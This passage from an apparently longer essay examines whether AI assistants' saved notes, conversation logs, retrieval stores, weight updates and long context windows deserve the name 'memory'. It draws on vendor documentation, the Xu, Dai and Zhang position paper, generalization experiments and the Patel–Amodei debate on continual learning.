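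Imported records are a harder case for this view. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes an experimental feature that lets users transfer memories from other companies' assistants into Claude. Suppose the entry "lives in Bristol" arrives this way. On the causal theory, Claude is in the same position as Roger after Lane has told him about the magic show. It has the information, but another system took part in the original conversation. Yet if the entry has the same wording and is stored in the same place as one Claude wrote itself, no test of the assistant's replies could tell them apart. The system can do the same things with the entry whatever its origin, though the origin can matter to someone deciding how far to trust it.

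The power to write is a weaker test. If the model itself must have this power, the test excludes the log, because the surrounding software records everything automatically. But it would also exclude most notes that models choose to save. In the memory tool that Anthropic provides to developers, Claude only requests that something be written or deleted, and the developer's application carries out the request on storage that the developer controls. If the power belongs to the assistant as a whole, including its software, the log passes the test.

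Choosing what to store can hardly be essential to memory, since people seldom decide which events they will remember. Permission to write is not enough either, since allowing an assistant to edit the staff manual would not by itself make the manual the assistant's memory.

A test based on revision alone would wrongly count the manual as memory and exclude the log, because the company may issue a new edition of the manual every year, whereas the log never changes. Those who hold this view will say they mean revision based on the system's own experience. That makes origin part of the test again, and leaves open whether a log with the right origin falls short of memory because nobody revises it.

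The survey by Hu and colleagues can be read either way. It describes formation as selective, in contrast to storing the whole history verbatim, but then allows for a minimal version that simply adds each raw observation to what is already there:

M′ = Mₜ ∪ {oₜ}

The memory systems its definitions cover also include "passive buffers". If the tidying step is allowed to do nothing, an append-only log is the simplest case of the cycle.

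There is a good reason to accept the log as memory. The April entry lists the user's home as Leeds and the August entry lists it as Bristol, so a model that receives both with their dates can work out where the user lives now. The model then makes the revision each time someone asks, instead of once in August. People often remember both a friend's old address and the new one, and their memory isn't defective if they know which is current.

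The trouble is that the model may not receive both entries. Suppose that the user mentioned Leeds in 30 conversations before she moved and has mentioned Bristol once. The search returns five passages. If all 31 match the question equally well and the program picks among them at random, the chance that the Bristol remark gets through is

5 / 31 ≈ 16%

A program that gave more weight to recent entries would do much better. The problem would not arise in a store where the conflict had been resolved in August, because that store would contain only the current address.

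Revision can also introduce errors. If the August remark was about the user's sister and the system took it to be about the user, it would replace a correct address with a wrong one. Someone could trace the mistake and restore the entry only if the log had been kept. Experiments would have to show whether constructed memories give better answers than searches of the raw history. The word "memory" fits the diary and not the manual because of where the diary's contents came from, and revision mostly affects how well a diary serves its purpose.

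### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini save

The leading assistants now have features that their makers call memory, all of which write and revise records of users' conversations. The table summarizes how these features work in late 2026, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's help page, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* with its accompanying answers. The information on when Gemini uses what it has saved comes from Google's documentation on personalized answers.

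| Assistant | What it saves | When it uses this | How users delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A summary that it keeps updating, or a list of separate memories in the older version | When earlier context seems likely to improve a reply; it does not search the history every time | Delete the memory and every source that contains the information, including the original chat |
| Claude | Short entries by topic, written during the chat | In later chats; on paid plans it can also search old chats when the user asks | Edit or delete a topic, or reset the whole memory |
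| Gemini | Insights drawn from saved chats, a summary, and the user's standing instructions | When it judges that past chats, instructions or connected apps could help | Edit the summary or delete the chat; delete instructions separately |

What an assistant saves depends on policy as well as on usefulness. By default, Claude does not add health matters to its memory, so it would not save the remark about penicillin in March. The user can switch on a setting for sensitive topics, but Anthropic says this applies only from then on. If she switched it on in May, Claude would still have no entry in June for the allergy, although on a paid plan a search of her old chats might find it. Google warns that Gemini may use sensitive information from chats whenever its memory is on.

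The companies' own accounts also show why revision matters. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a project deadline that moves to September. An earlier version of Claude's memory summarized chats once a day, but Claude can now record the change during the conversation, so the new date is available in the next one. OpenAI changed its system in June 2026, and the technology site Thurrott quotes the company as saying that old saved memories "often became stale" and could contradict one another. The replacement reviews past chats in the background, a process OpenAI calls "dreaming".

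OpenAI points out that a memory can become false as time passes, even if nobody says anything new. "The user is planning their birthday party for next Saturday" is out of date by Sunday. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that accuracy over time rose from 52.2% for the 2025 system to 75.1% for the new one in OpenAI's tests. Recall of facts was higher for both systems, at 67.9% and 82.8%. These are internal evaluations, but the gap between the two measures suggests that keeping facts up to date is harder than recalling them.

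Deleting a fact often takes more work than saving it. Suppose the allergist has ruled out the allergy and the user wants every mention of it deleted. If ChatGPT saved the allergy as a separate memory, deleting the March chat may leave that memory in place, and deleting the memory leaves the chat. She has to remove both, along with any file or connected email that mentions the allergy, and OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days. An option labelled "Don't mention this again" reduces references to the subject but does not delete the source. In Claude, a memory entry also remains after the user deletes the chat it came from.

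Gemini's memory is tied more closely to the original record. Google tells users to delete a past chat if they want Gemini to stop using information from it. Chats are also deleted automatically after 18 months unless the user chooses another period, so this form of forgetting depends on a chat's age, regardless of its importance. For information from a connected app, Google explains that users have to both delete the chats that mention it and disconnect the app, because either source alone could supply it again.

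Connected apps don't fit the view that memory must come from experience. With a user's permission, ChatGPT's memory can draw on their Gmail account, which may contain years of messages from before they first used ChatGPT. Judged by their origin, those messages are closer to documents supplied to the system than to a record of its own experience. OpenAI and Anthropic also use the word "memory" differently for old conversations. OpenAI lists past chats among the sources of ChatGPT's memory, whereas Anthropic describes searching past chats as retrieval-augmented generation and treats memory as a separate feature.

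## The view that only a lasting change in the model is memory

When ChatGPT or Claude saves a note about a user, the software can add the note to later prompts, but the model's weights don't change. On the strictest view of memory, the note is only a record, because the model has learned nothing. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) defend this view in their position paper, *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*.

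The paper's argument is more qualified than its title. The current version accepts that stored notes are often a better choice than retraining, and that a frozen model can reason well about what it finds in them. It objects to describing an assistant with a growing collection of notes as if the model itself were learning.

### Changing the context and changing the model

Xu and colleagues divide the ways of altering a model's output into two groups. One changes the context, C, by adding instructions, retrieved passages, tool results or files that describe a skill. The other changes what they call the adaptive state, θ. This includes the model's weights, adapters (small sets of extra weights trained on top of the original ones) and any other policy that the system has learned and keeps. If a system only ever changes C, then

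θₜ = θ₀

in every session t. The model is the same after a thousand sessions as it was before the first, a condition that Xu and colleagues call the "frozen novice" problem.

One of their examples is Reflexion, an agent that writes a criticism of each failed attempt and reads it before trying again. Its developers call this "verbal reinforcement learning", but the model's weights stay the same however many criticisms it writes.

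Proponents of this view compare a system that relies on stored records to a person who writes a lesson in a diary. The diary helps her only if she consults it, which she will do only if the situation reminds her of what she wrote. Someone who has absorbed the lesson has it available in every situation. Without the diary, the first person is no better off than before she wrote the lesson down.

"Everywhere" is too strong even for people, who often fail to retrieve what they have learned. The line between θ and C is also less clear than the symbols suggest. The trained caches in *Cartridges* get their numbers from gradient descent, as weights do, but the software loads them into the context and can leave them out. An adapter is also a file that software loads, and Xu and colleagues recommend adapters partly because engineers can switch them off. In both cases, removing the file removes whatever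 the model learned from the training. Taking the record away therefore separates the two groups less neatly than it separates the two people.

### Fast records and slow learning

The paper cites as support the theory of complementary learning systems, which James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995. In this theory, the hippocampus quickly records particular episodes, while the neocortex slowly learns what many episodes have in common. The brain gradually transfers knowledge from the hippocampus to the neocortex, partly during sleep, in a process called consolidation.

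Having two systems solves a problem that artificial networks also face. If a network changes its weights enough to store a new episode at once, it tends to overwrite what it learned earlier, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. A fast store can hold the episode while the slow system learns from it gradually.

Xu and colleagues think that most agents have only the fast half. They illustrate what is missing with a 1981 study by Michelene Chi and co-workers that compared how beginners and experts sort physics problems. Beginners grouped problems that looked alike, such as those with an inclined plane. Experts grouped problems by the principle needed to solve them, such as conservation of energy. On this account, becoming an expert means reorganizing knowledge, which a longer list of solved problems would not achieve.

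Some agents already reorganize their notes between sessions. The MemGPT team has proposed "sleep-time compute" to do this, but Xu and colleagues object that it rewrites text without changing the model's weights, so the agent remains "a well-organized novice". The same objection would apply to OpenAI's "dreaming" if it changes only the information ChatGPT has saved.

The paper recommends adding a second channel through which selected experience changes the adaptive state, for example by periodic background training. Engineers would need to know where each piece of training material came from, keep earlier versions of the model and reject any update that made it worse at other tasks. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how to do this reliably at the scale of the leading models.

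They would still leave a lot in the external store, including anything temporary or specific to one user. The penicillin allergy is an example, since the allergist's July finding would be much easier to record there than in the weights. So an assistant built on the paper's advice would never have what the title calls "true memory" of the allergy.

The theory of complementary learning systems also gives little support for the title. Psychologists call what the hippocampus records episodic memory, even before the neocortex has learned from it. If a vector database corresponds to the hippocampus, as Xu and colleagues suggest, that is a reason to call it memory. They could reply that the hippocampus is part of the brain and changes physically when it records an episode. But that would make the database a poor counterpart to the hippocampus, and the theory would apply less to agents than the paper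 assumes.

### A theorem about unseen combinations

The paper's main argument that the distinction matters in practice is a theorem about generalization. Suppose that an assistant in a hospital pharmacy has to say whether two drugs are safe together. If it deals with k drugs, the number of pairs is

N = k(k − 1)/2

so 100 drugs make 4,950 pairs. The assistant has a record of the right answer for n of them.

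A retrieval system looks the answer up if the pair is on record. Otherwise it retrieves a fixed number of similar examples and leaves the frozen model to work out the answer. Xu and colleagues assume that the model gets at most a fraction α of these unseen pairs right, however well it reasons about the examples. Even if the system never makes a mistake on a recorded pair, its overall accuracy is at most

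n/N + (1 − n/N)α

To reach a target accuracy of 1 − δ, it therefore needs

n ≥ N(1 − δ − α)/(1 − α)

With 100 drugs and a target of 90%, the requirement depends heavily on α:

| Accuracy ceiling on unseen pairs (α) | Share of pairs that the store must hold | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 3,960 |
| 0.85 | 33% | 1,650 |
| 0.9 or higher | No minimum | No minimum |

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of drugs. If α stays at 0.5, doubling the list to 200 drugs raises the requirement from 3,960 pairs to 15,920.

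A trained model might need far fewer examples. Suppose that the right answers follow some rule from a family whose complexity is d. (For yes-or-no questions, d is the largest number of cases that the family can label in every possible way.) A suitable learner can then reach the target with confidence 1 − β from a number of examples proportional to

(d log(1/δ) + log(1/β))/δ

Here k does not appear. If the rule is simple and d stays the same as the list grows, roughly the same number of examples is enough for 100 drugs as for 1,000.

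The first row of the table makes retrieval look worse than it is. If safe and unsafe pairs are equally common, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. When the answers follow no pattern, a trained model can do no better than that on unseen pairs, so it also needs 3,960 examples. Training has an advantage only if the answers follow a rule that training can find and the frozen model can't infer from the examples in its prompt.

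The theorem assumes the middle condition. It applies to an "appropriate learner" with the right family of rules, which fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a small set of examples) may not produce. In the comparison, the learner also uses all n examples, while the frozen model gets only the few that the search returns. Xu and colleagues concede that more examples or a better prompt could raise α, and that the theorem does not apply once α reaches the target.

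The researchers propose an experiment to test the practical claim about performance but have not run it. An agent would meet concepts separately over many sessions and then have to combine them in new ways. The researchers would compare four versions of the same model: one that searches its past episodes, one that searches summaries of rules, one that trains on its experience and one that combines these methods. All four would have the same number of examples and the same computing budget. If a model with fixed weights consistently did as well as one that kept learning, the claim would fail for that kind of task.

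But the theorem is about how many examples a system needs before it can answer new questions, and no result of this kind could settle what "memory" means. A student who can repeat every answer she has been shown has a good memory, even if she understands the subject too poorly to work out a new one.

### Old memories and new ones

The paper's table of memory types conflicts with its title. It lists working memory in the context window, episodic memory in an external store, semantic memory in the pretrained weights, and "experiential" memory in an adaptive state that changes with the agent's experience. Xu and colleagues therefore call the first two memory in the table, although according to the title they are not true memory. Elsewhere they use the narrower term "internalized memory" for a durable change in the adaptive state. The claim is hard to dispute if it is only about internalized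 memory, since saving a note does not change the weights.

Human amnesia also counts against making lasting change a condition for having memory. People with anterograde amnesia form few new memories of events, but they still have memory, since they typically keep many from before their illness or injury. A frozen model is in a similar position. Nothing a user says will change its weights, but it can still reproduce much of *Frankenstein* from them.

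People can also be lastingly changed by an experience they cannot recall. Henry Molaison, the best-known amnesia patient, practised tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. He improved from day to day, but each day he did not recall having tried it before. The practice had changed him in the way that Xu and colleagues want agents to change. An assistant with a searchable log, by contrast, can report what happened in March without having become better at anything. Psychologists count Molaison's skill as procedural memory, but most people who ask an assistant whether it remembers March are asking about the conversation they had then.

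Whether a saved note counts as memory also depends on whether the change must be in the model or can be in the assistant as a whole. The note leaves the model unchanged but affects how the assistant will behave later, which is enough for the Stanford Encyclopedia's broadest definition of memory. Xu and colleagues recognize both kinds of improvement and ask developers to report them separately, which doesn't require deciding which kind is memory.

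### Four objections

One of the four objections Xu and colleagues discuss is that context windows will become so large that nobody will need to change the weights. They agree that a longer window may raise α, perhaps to the point where the theorem no longer applies. But the model loses whatever it worked out from the text once the text is no longer in the window.

Another objection is that models already learn rules in context. Given a few worked examples, a large model can often infer a procedure that was not in its training data. In simplified models, attention can carry out the same computation as gradient descent. Xu and colleagues reply that any such update is temporary, because the model has to infer the rule again once the examples are removed.

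One can also treat memories, skills and rules as points on one scale of compression. A full record of a task is the least compressed, a written skill is shorter, and a rule in the weights is the most compressed. On this view, no sharp boundary separates a memo from a memory. The paper responds that the scale helps engineers decide what to store where, but doesn't determine whether the model has changed. A written rule can generalize well from the context, as long as the software supplies it. Voyager, an agent that saves its skills as code, still depends on its original model to combine them.

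The last objection is that a system can learn what to retrieve while the language model stays frozen. Xu and colleagues accept a lasting change in the retrieval policy as a form of adaptation if it comes from experience. This is a considerable concession, because such a system can meet their standard without any change to the language model.

Two parts of the view remain after these replies. One is that adding notes to a store does not change a frozen model, which is true by definition. The other is a prediction that, on some tasks, training a model on its experience will help it with new problems more than letting it read about that experience would.

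### Generalizing from text and from weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found that knowledge in the weights can be much harder to use in new situations than knowledge in the prompt, although the diary comparison suggests the opposite. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in the prompt or through fine-tuning.

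One dataset had 3,600 short descriptions of fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For some celebrities, the name always came before the description. The test gave the description first and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the right name and three wrong ones. With the whole dataset in the prompt, the model was nearly always right. After ordinary fine-tuning, it was almost never right, although random guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. Fine-tuning had taught it to prefer names that had appeared at the end of a sentence, whatever the question.

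Putting the facts in the prompt had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning when the researchers used made-up words. They trained the model on a hundred comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated in ten examples, and asked about the reverse. They also tested syllogisms, where the model has to combine two statements such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". In both tests, the model still did better with the facts in the prompt than after fine-tuning.

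The gap was smaller on a richer dataset of 2,200 short documents about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense names in place of the real ones. Fine-tuning on these documents allowed some correct reversals, perhaps because other facts in them supported the same conclusion. The prompt still worked better overall, but neither method worked well for categories about which the model had learned only one fact.

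The researchers then improved the training by having a model read the documents, write rephrasings and consequences of their content, and add these to the training set. Fine-tuning on the larger set often matched or beat putting the original documents in the prompt. The self-study method in *Cartridges* is similar, but it trains on generated conversations about a document instead of the document's own text. In both cases, the model has to work through the material in context before training on it helps much.

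These results come from two old models in the same family, and they don't show that context always generalizes better. On some tests, including syllogisms, the smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse with the facts in its prompt than after ordinary fine-tuning. The experiments do show that information in the weights isn't automatically "available everywhere", since a model can learn a fact and still be unable to use it in the other direction.

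Xu and colleagues rely more on Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ParamMem*, whose work they describe as a direct comparison between keeping an agent's reflections in its weights and keeping them in a store. The agent gets up to five attempts at a problem. In one design, called DoT-bank, it searches a store of solutions to similar problems and puts them in the prompt. In the other, ParamAgent, a separate model trained on examples of possible mistakes writes advice for each attempt. The table gives the percentage of problems solved when Llama 3.1 8B did the work:

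| Test | No reflection | DoT-bank (search) | ParamAgent (trained module) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 59.15 | 79.56 | 82.93 |
| MBPP (programming) | 47.61 | 64.82 | 67.00 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 48.20 | 73.02 | 67.99 |
| HotpotQA (questions) | 57.67 | 72.00 | 78.33 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (questions) | 40.33 | 80.33 | 88.67 |

The trained module won on four of the five tests, but this is not a clean comparison of weights with context, because the module's advice goes into the prompt of a model whose weights have not changed. The module was also trained on different material, examples written by another model, GPT-4o-mini. When Llama wrote the examples itself, ParamAgent's score on HumanEval fell to 78.05, slightly below the search system's, though it still led on HotpotQA.

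Yao and colleagues designed the module to give more varied advice so that the agent would not keep making the same mistake. This variety may explain much of the improvement. Retroformer, an earlier system whose module was trained to give accurate advice, scored 42.82 on MBPP, lower than the model scored without reflection. Combining the trained module with the search gave the best result for Llama on MATH, 75.45.

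Xu and colleagues also write that the advantage of weights over a store grew on types of question held out from training. The reported scores don't show this, because they include no comparison between familiar and held-out types of question. Xu and colleagues are more cautious when summarizing other research. In the studies they cite, retrieval was particularly good for adding facts, fine-tuning sometimes had the highest overall accuracy, and the two sometimes generalized equally well to new kinds of input.

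Han, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Lookups to Lessons*, made a more direct attempt to turn retrieved text into weights. Their system, ResMem, adds a separate network with 1.54 billion weights to Mistral-7B and leaves the original model frozen. It learns in three steps:

1. A search program finds passages related to a piece of Wikipedia text. The original model reads them, then predicts each next token of the text, and the researchers save its predictions.
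2. The same model reads the text without the passages. The added network proposes a correction to its score for every possible next token.
3. Training adjusts the network until the corrected predictions resemble those the model made with the passages.

When someone later asks a question, the system doesn't search. It calculates

final scores = original scores + γ × correction

where γ sets the strength of the correction.

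Across 38,627 questions from five datasets, the average F1 score, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer, rose from 32.83 to 34.48. Ordinary retrieval with a keyword search averaged about 29.5, lower than the model's score without any help. The comparison is therefore a weak test of retrieval, because the retrieved passages evidently hurt this model's answers as often as they helped.

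The improvement was also small for a network trained on all of English Wikipedia. ResMem was designed to protect what the model already knew. With one setting of γ for all the questions, it corrected 704 of the model's wrong answers but made 381 right ones wrong, a net gain of 323, or less than 1%. MLP Memory, the earlier network that imitates a retriever, corrected 633 and made 482 wrong.

ResMem creates a lasting store of knowledge in weights, but the knowledge comes from an encyclopedia the researchers chose. Like the library in Digital Andy's database, it has little to do with the system's own past. Yao and colleagues' module learned mostly from examples another model wrote. None of these studies tests whether an agent keeps improving at new tasks because training on its own experience has changed it, which is what Xu and colleagues most want to see.

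### Whether longer contexts can replace continual learning

The same question has come up in a public debate about how soon AI can take over office jobs. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, host Dwarkesh Patel argued that the main thing language models lack is continual learning, the ability to get better at a job while doing it. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to use them to help with his podcast. They did many tasks passably, but he couldn't help them improve as he could a human editor.

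Patel asks readers to imagine a saxophone teacher who gives each student only one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next student, who has never played. Nobody learns to play this way, however good the instructions become. Patel thinks users who keep revising a prompt are in much the same position as the teacher.

Patel acknowledges that models do learn within a session. If he rewrites a bad paragraph and explains why, the model's next suggestions may be good, but what it has learned about his taste is lost when the session ends. Summaries save only part of it. The coding assistant Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement that it and Patel had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn a white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032.

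Some readers expected it sooner. One who had worked on the forecast *AI 2027* gave even odds that it would happen by the end of 2028, reasoning that AI would be speeding up AI research by then. Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether models lack something that people have. He argued that people learn at work largely by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and that training with feedback could do the same for a model. Current models need more examples and are worse at judging their own work, but he saw these as differences of degree. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with Patel that the problem is important.

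In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argued that the labs' own behaviour counted against short timelines. If a human-like learner were close, there would be little point in training models separately to use a web browser or Excel. He expected labs to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but thought reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years.

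Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks much of this learning may be unnecessary. In *Dario Amodei*, an interview from early 2026, Patel asked him when an AI could match an editor with six months' experience. Amodei replied that models start a job with far broader knowledge than a person and can learn the rest from their context. He described learning in context as somewhat weaker and shorter-term than human learning on the job, but said that a million tokens could amount to days of human learning. For example, a model can read a company's code into its context, while a new programmer might need six months to understand it.

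Patel objected that programming is a special case, because the code records what earlier programmers worked out. In most other jobs, much of what an experienced employee knows is not written down. He also said that people report worse results with very long contexts. Amodei attributed this to training models on shorter contexts than they later have to handle. "This isn't a research problem," he said. "This is an engineering and inference problem." Part of that problem is storing the key-value cache.

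The size of the problem depends on how an employee's experience is turned into tokens. Kfir and Kfir assume 30,000 tokens a day for conversations with an assistant, which comes to about 5.4 million tokens over six months. If the models' context windows were long enough, the cache would take up roughly 700 gigabytes for Llama 3.1 8B and half that for Qwen3.6-27B. But Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that a million tokens can hold at most half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots. At that rate, a thousand hours of work would take two billion tokens. A written log would be much smaller, but someone would have to decide what to write down, and Patel's complaint about summaries would apply again.

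Amodei said that Anthropic was also working on continual learning, which would change the model itself, and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two. He guessed that an AI able to replace the experienced editor was one to three years away, and compared that guess to a coin toss. Patel had given even odds for 2032, several years later than Amodei's guess.

Patel and Amodei hardly disagreed about what happens inside a model. Patel accepts that a model learns during a session, and Amodei doesn't suggest that reading a company's code changes the model's weights. Xu and colleagues would say that a model with six months of work in its context has internalized none of it. Someone hiring an editor would care only if the model did the job worse as a result, or if the record of that work were ever missing.

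## Whether a large context window makes retrieval a form of memory

Amodei's case for long contexts treats the text in a model's window as a substitute for what an employee remembers. Retrieval is one way to fill that window, so it may seem to follow that retrieval systems work from memory as well. Written out, the argument is:

1. What a model holds in its context is memory.
2. Retrieval systems put documents in the model's context.
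3. Therefore, retrieval systems are memory-based.

Calling the context window "memory" doesn't show that retrieval is memory-based, because the word is used in two senses. The context window is memory in the sense that the model uses information there, while "memory-based" describes where a system gets its information. A cook who looks up a recipe and keeps "200 grams of flour" in mind on her way to the cupboard has the quantity in her working memory, but we wouldn't say she is baking from memory. A larger window makes the two senses easier to confuse, because a model that can hold a thousand retrieved pages seems to have a great deal in its memory.

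Using one meaning of "memory" throughout doesn't fix the argument. If memory is wherever the model uses information, the conclusion is true, but a chatbot with no retrieval also has memory in that sense, because the user's question is in its context. If memory is where information comes from, the premise that context is memory is false, because the text could have come from a user who just typed it. The argument would then need a further premise, that the searched store is itself a memory. The size of the context window doesn't support that premise, though there are other reasons to accept it, including the older technical sense of "memory-based".

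Mei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models*, keep place and source apart in their notation. They write the context C as the output of a function A that assembles several parts:

C = A(c_instr, c_know, c_tools, c_mem, c_state, c_query)

Retrieved documents belong to c_know and information from earlier interactions to c_mem. But the model computes P(Y | C), the probability of an output Y given the whole assembled context C. It receives information about a part's source only if the software writes that into the text. The survey itself does not reserve the word "memory" for c_mem, since it elsewhere describes RAG as "a form of external memory".

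### The same sentence by four routes

Suppose that a prompt contains the sentence "People allergic to penicillin should not take amoxicillin", and ends with a question about an infected tooth. The sentence could have got there in four ways:

- The user copied it from a leaflet and pasted it in with her question.
- A search program found it in a library of drug leaflets.
- A search program found it in a log of the user's earlier conversations, in one of which she had quoted it.
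- The user wrote it in the first turn of the current conversation, and it has been in the prompt ever since.

If two prompts contain the same tokens in the same order, a model with the same weights gives any particular answer the same probability in both cases, apart from rounding. The replies may still differ because assistants usually choose among likely words at random, so a difference between them would not show how the text got into the prompt.

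Software often labels retrieved text or adds a date to a line from a log, and those extra tokens can change the model's answer. The model is then responding to the label, which may be false. Ho, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*, format long documents as a record of tool calls, as if the model had fetched the text one chunk at a time, although no tool runs. They chose this format because such markers appear throughout models' later training, so models should keep track of the chunk boundaries well.

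With saved caches, the same text can leave the model in different states. *From Prefix Cache to Fusion RAG Cache* (2026) explains that reusing the cache of an identical opening is equivalent to rereading it, but joining the caches of separately processed passages is not, because each was computed without the others in view. The attention between passages is missing, and the answers get worse. A difference in a sentence's history can show up in a test only if it affects the computation, as this one does.

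The four routes do differ in what would have happened in other circumstances:

| Route | If the question had been worded differently | In a new conversation tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted with the question | Still in the prompt | Missing unless someone supplies it again |
| Found in the library | Possibly missing | Available if a search finds it |
| Found in the log | Possibly missing | Available if a search finds it |
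| In the prompt since the first turn | Still in the prompt | Missing unless someone supplies it again |

These differences are in the system around the model, and an engineer could measure them. They don't distinguish the library from the log, which differ only in how the sentence got into the store.

People who consider the context window to be memory must count all four cases. Those who consider searchable stores to be memory will count the library and the log. If a memory has to come from the system's own experience, the log counts but the library doesn't, and the sentence from the first turn is at most a short-term memory. People who require a lasting change in the model, or a compressed state that remains after the text is gone, will count none of the four. The model gives the same answer in every case, so these people can't be disagreeing about what it does with the sentence.

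### Retrieval without a large window, and a large window without retrieval

Lewis and colleagues called the index in the original RAG system "non-parametric memory" for reasons unrelated to the size of the context window. Their generator read each 100-word passage separately, so it never had to hold more than the question, one passage of about 133 tokens and its own answer. The index contained 21 million passages, or about 2.8 billion tokens, nearly 22,000 times the context window of Llama 3.1.

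A context window large enough to hold the whole document collection makes search unnecessary. *Don't Do RAG* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes cache-augmented generation, in which the system processes all the documents in advance and saves the key-value cache. To answer a question, it loads the cache and adds the question at the end. It then cuts the cache back to its original length, so the next question starts from the same state.

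They tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on collections of up to 64 documents, or 85,000 tokens, for which the cache takes up about 11 gigabytes. On the largest collection, the model took 92 seconds to answer when it had to process all the documents afresh, and 2.3 seconds with the saved cache. Its answers were usually slightly closer to the reference answers than those of the retrieval systems. Retrieval was sometimes faster, though. A keyword search took less than a millisecond, and the model answered in 0.7 seconds with three retrieved passages.

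Preloading also requires choosing which documents to load before the question is known. *Enhancing Cache-Augmented Generation (CAG) with Adaptive Contextual Compression for Scalable Knowledge Integration* (2025) describes using records of past queries, among other things, to predict which documents people will need. The selection can still leave out the one document needed to answer the question. The cache goes out of date when the documents change, and the paper suggests combining it with retrieval for anything that changes often.

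Preloading is impractical for very large collections, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. *CoinRAG* (2026) describes the memory demands of attending to an entire corpus as severe. Even if Llama 3.1 8B had a window large enough to hold Lewis and colleagues' index, the cache would take up about 367 terabytes, at 131,072 bytes per token.

### What a larger window changes

A larger window lets a system fetch more passages. Llama 3.1's window holds about 960 passages of 100 words, and a window of a million tokens holds about 7,500. The search can therefore be less precise. In the example of the user who moved from Leeds to Bristol, a search that returned all 31 remarks about her home would certainly include the one about Bristol, though the model would still have to work out that Bristol is her current home. The model can also compare more passages with one another.

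Finally, a large window lets fetched text stay in context for longer. *Heterogeneous LLM Serving with General-Purpose Processing-Near-Memory for Retrieval-Based Sparse Attention* (Ham, Bae and colleagues, 2026) examines three sets of records from coding agents. The median context length was between 83,000 and 149,000 tokens, depending on the set, and the longest context approached a million. In each turn, 94 to 97% of the prompt was already in the cache. A manual page that an agent fetched at the start of a task could therefore stay in its context for the rest of the task, just as a sentence from the user's first message would. An agent with a small window would have had to drop or summarize the page and perhaps search for it again.

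All this matters a good deal to how well a system works, but it doesn't change where the page came from, and it normally lasts only as long as the task. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) treats the key-value cache as a memory but notes that the cache is discarded once inference is complete.

### Searching inside the context

The difference described so far between holding a text in context and searching for it may be only one of degree, because attention is itself a search over stored keys. The case for this view has become stronger as engineers have built ordinary search methods into attention.

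Wu, Rabe and colleagues (2022), in *Memorizing Transformers*, did so in a single layer. Their model read a document in pieces of 512 tokens and added the keys and values from each piece to a store, which could hold up to 262,000 of them. For every new token, the layer searched the store for the 32 keys closest to the token's query. Each attention head then combined the result, V_m, with ordinary attention to nearby text, V_c:

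V = gV_m + (1 − g)V_c

Here g is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learned in training. Most heads learned to rely almost entirely on the store. With 8,192 stored pairs, the model's perplexity on mathematical papers fell from 3.29 to 2.49, and in formal proofs it looked up the definitions of lemmas it was using.

Wu and colleagues say that their model "unifies attention and retrieval". They call the store "external memory", but it held only the model's own vectors for earlier parts of the same document, and they emptied it before each new document. The store was much closer to a context window than to Lewis and colleagues' library, both in where its contents came from and in how long they lasted.

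Leading open models now search their contexts routinely. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes a small component, the "lightning indexer", that scores every earlier token before the main attention runs. The score of a token with index key k is

I = w₁ReLU(q₁·k) + w₂ReLU(q₂·k) + …

where the queries q and weights w come from the current token, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The main attention then uses only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. In a context of 128,000 tokens, that is 1.6% of the text.

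With full attention, the three tokens from March, "allergic", "to" and "penicillin", had weights of 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. If an indexer keeps two tokens and drops "to", the other two get 0.27 and 0.73, and the mixture hardly changes. If it drops "penicillin" instead, the model loses the most important word, even though that word is still in its context.

Ham and colleagues call this family of methods "retrieval-based sparse attention" and divide it into five stages: building an index, scoring, selecting, gathering and attending. The first four could also be the stages of a document search. The models keep the tokens they don't select, because those tokens may be selected for the next token, so a request with a million tokens of context still takes up 78 to 137 gigabytes in the three models the researchers examined.

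At that length, scoring every token becomes the slowest part of reading a prompt. In *AttentionIndex*, Park and Hwu (2026) found that selection took 53 to 58% of the time in two current models. Using a method from database search, they group similar index keys into clusters, find the clusters that best match the query, and score only the tokens in those clusters. This made reading 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast.

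The search can miss tokens that a full search would select. HiSA, an earlier shortcut that groups neighbouring tokens instead of similar ones, found 84% of those tokens when the context was 16,000 tokens long, but only 42% at 256,000. At a million tokens, Park and Hwu's method found 10 to 17 percentage points more of them than HiSA did. A vector database fails in the same way when it stores the right paragraph but doesn't return it. So such a model can search for any sentence in its context, but may not find it.

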